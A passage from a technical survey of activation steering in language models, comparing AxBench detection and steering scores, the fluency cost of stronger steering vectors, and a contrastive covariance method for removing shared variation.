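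The disagreement about layers is harder to settle. Billa's concepts responded mainly in late layers, while Panickssery and colleagues got their largest effects at about layer 13 of 32. They measured different outcomes. Billa measured the probability of one particular word, which a late layer can change directly. Sycophancy isn't tied to a single word, so the later layers have to turn it into a choice of answer. Billa's test on refusal also worked at a middle layer. No one has yet computed all these predictors on the same behaviours and layers. Doing so would show whether the output-layer score improves predictions for behaviours of this kind.

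### Detecting a concept and steering with it

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared how well directions detect a concept and how well they steer the model's output. It tested 500 concepts, most of them topics or features of text, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, using two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and 144 training examples per concept.

The detection score is the chance that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it. For steering, another language model rated each reply from 0 to 2 on three things: whether it contained the concept, whether it followed the user's instruction, and whether it was fluent. The overall steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero.

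| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Asking a language model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Classifier that only counts words | 0.914 | |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA (a light form of retraining) | | 0.615 |

The mean difference came first in detection, in a statistical tie with the linear classifier and ReFT-r1. In steering, it scored about a quarter as high as a written instruction. The classifier detected concepts as well as the mean difference but steered less than half as well, a pattern that often appeared with truth directions too. The detection test was fairly easy, since counting words scored 0.914, so a high score is weak evidence that a direction captures an abstract concept.

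A vector sometimes changes behaviour more than a prompt does. When Panickssery and colleagues tested a 13B model, the vector alone gave the target behaviour a higher probability than a written instruction did for four of the seven behaviours. For corrigibility, the instruction raised the probability to 0.79, the vector to 0.83, and both together to 0.93. Prompting probably works better for topics, such as a bridge, because it is easy to ask a model to mention one.

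Later work has also improved the weak result for sparse autoencoders. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used labelled examples to select and name the features and came close to LoRA's performance on AxBench, so the choice of feature had evidently limited the method's performance before.

### What larger steps cost

Making a weak vector stronger helps only up to a point. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths per concept, and for every method, the replies followed the user's instruction less well as the strength increased. The concept became more prominent at the later layers, but at the earlier layers it eventually faded again.

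Researchers can use the harmonic mean of the concept, instruction and fluency ratings to judge whether a stronger step's gain in the concept outweighs the losses in the other two. A reply rated 1 for the concept and 2 for both instruction and fluency scores 1.5 overall. If doubling the step raises the concept rating to 2 but lowers the other two to 1, the overall score falls to 1.2.

Panickssery and colleagues also found that large multipliers degraded open-ended text, so they limited the range they used. Multiple-choice tests cannot detect this damage because they compare the scores of two answer tokens without having the model write any text. The predictors from Braun and *Signatures of Steerability* therefore help predict which vectors change the model's choice of answer, but not which ones do so without degrading its writing.

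### Removing what other concepts share

If a poor direction needs a larger step to have the same effect, a cleaner direction should cost less fluency. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, remove variation that the target concept shares with other concepts. Their method has four steps:

1. Average the codes for each concept and subtract the mean of all these averages. This gives the target's displacement δ, much as with the emotion directions in Claude.
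2. For each concept, compute a scatter matrix S, which records how far its codes lie from that common mean in every direction.
3. Form A = S(target) − r × (average S of the other concepts), where r sets how strongly to penalise shared variation.
4. Keep the k directions along which A is largest, and project δ onto the space they span.

For example, let the first coordinate of a code stand for sycophancy and the second for the topic of politics. The sycophantic examples are mostly political, so δ = (3,3). Suppose their scatter is [[10,9],[9,10]], and the other concepts vary little in sycophancy but a lot in politics, with average scatter [[1,0],[0,25]]. With r = 1,

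A = [[9,9],[9,−15]]

A is largest along the direction (3,1), and projecting δ onto it gives (3.6,1.2). The political part was as large as the sycophantic part before the projection and is a third as large after it, and this required no labels for politics. A larger r would remove more of it.

Xenos and colleagues tested this on ten AxBench concepts by drawing about 90% of the training examples from one topic. Without the projection, the concept direction had a cosine of 0.85 with the topic direction, and its steering score was 0.31, compared with 0.57 on balanced data. With the projection, the cosine was 0.07 and the score was 0.54, close to the 0.58 they got by deleting the known topic direction. Because they changed the examples, this is more direct evidence that contaminating a direction weakens steering than a correlation would be.

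They then compared the method with six other ways of steering on three models and four benchmarks, and it came first in all 12 combinations. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B:

| Method | AxBench (0–2) | Truthfulness (0–100) | Personality (0–100) | Emotion (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.17 | 79.5 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
| Written instruction | 1.03 | 71.9 | 70.4 | 76.7 |
| Mean difference | 0.48 | 84.8 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
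| Contrastive covariance steering | 0.84 | 92.2 | 82.4 | 89.4 |

Written instructions remained best on AxBench, but the new method beat them on the other three benchmarks in all three models. The AxBench scores are not comparable with those of Wu and colleagues because the judge and the selection of concepts differ. Xenos and colleagues chose k and r separately for each concept. With the same values for every concept, the AxBench score for Gemma was 0.70, still well above the score for the mean difference. In a check of the automatic judge, 23 human raters ranked five of the methods in the same order as it did.

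The method needs examples of other concepts, though five to ten other concepts gave most of the benefit. Scores declined somewhat with 50, possibly because some of the added concepts resembled the target. For example, the variation that sycophancy shares with politeness may be part of what makes a reply sycophantic, and the projection would remove some of it.

The gain in fluency was clearest in long conversations. In 20-turn conversations with Qwen3 8B about five AxBench concepts, Xenos and colleagues measured the share of replies that contained the concept and were reasonably fluent. With the mean difference, this share fell from 36% at the first reply to 10% at the last, as the model began to repeat itself. It fell from 91% to 71% with a written instruction, and from 93% to 80% with contrastive covariance steering.
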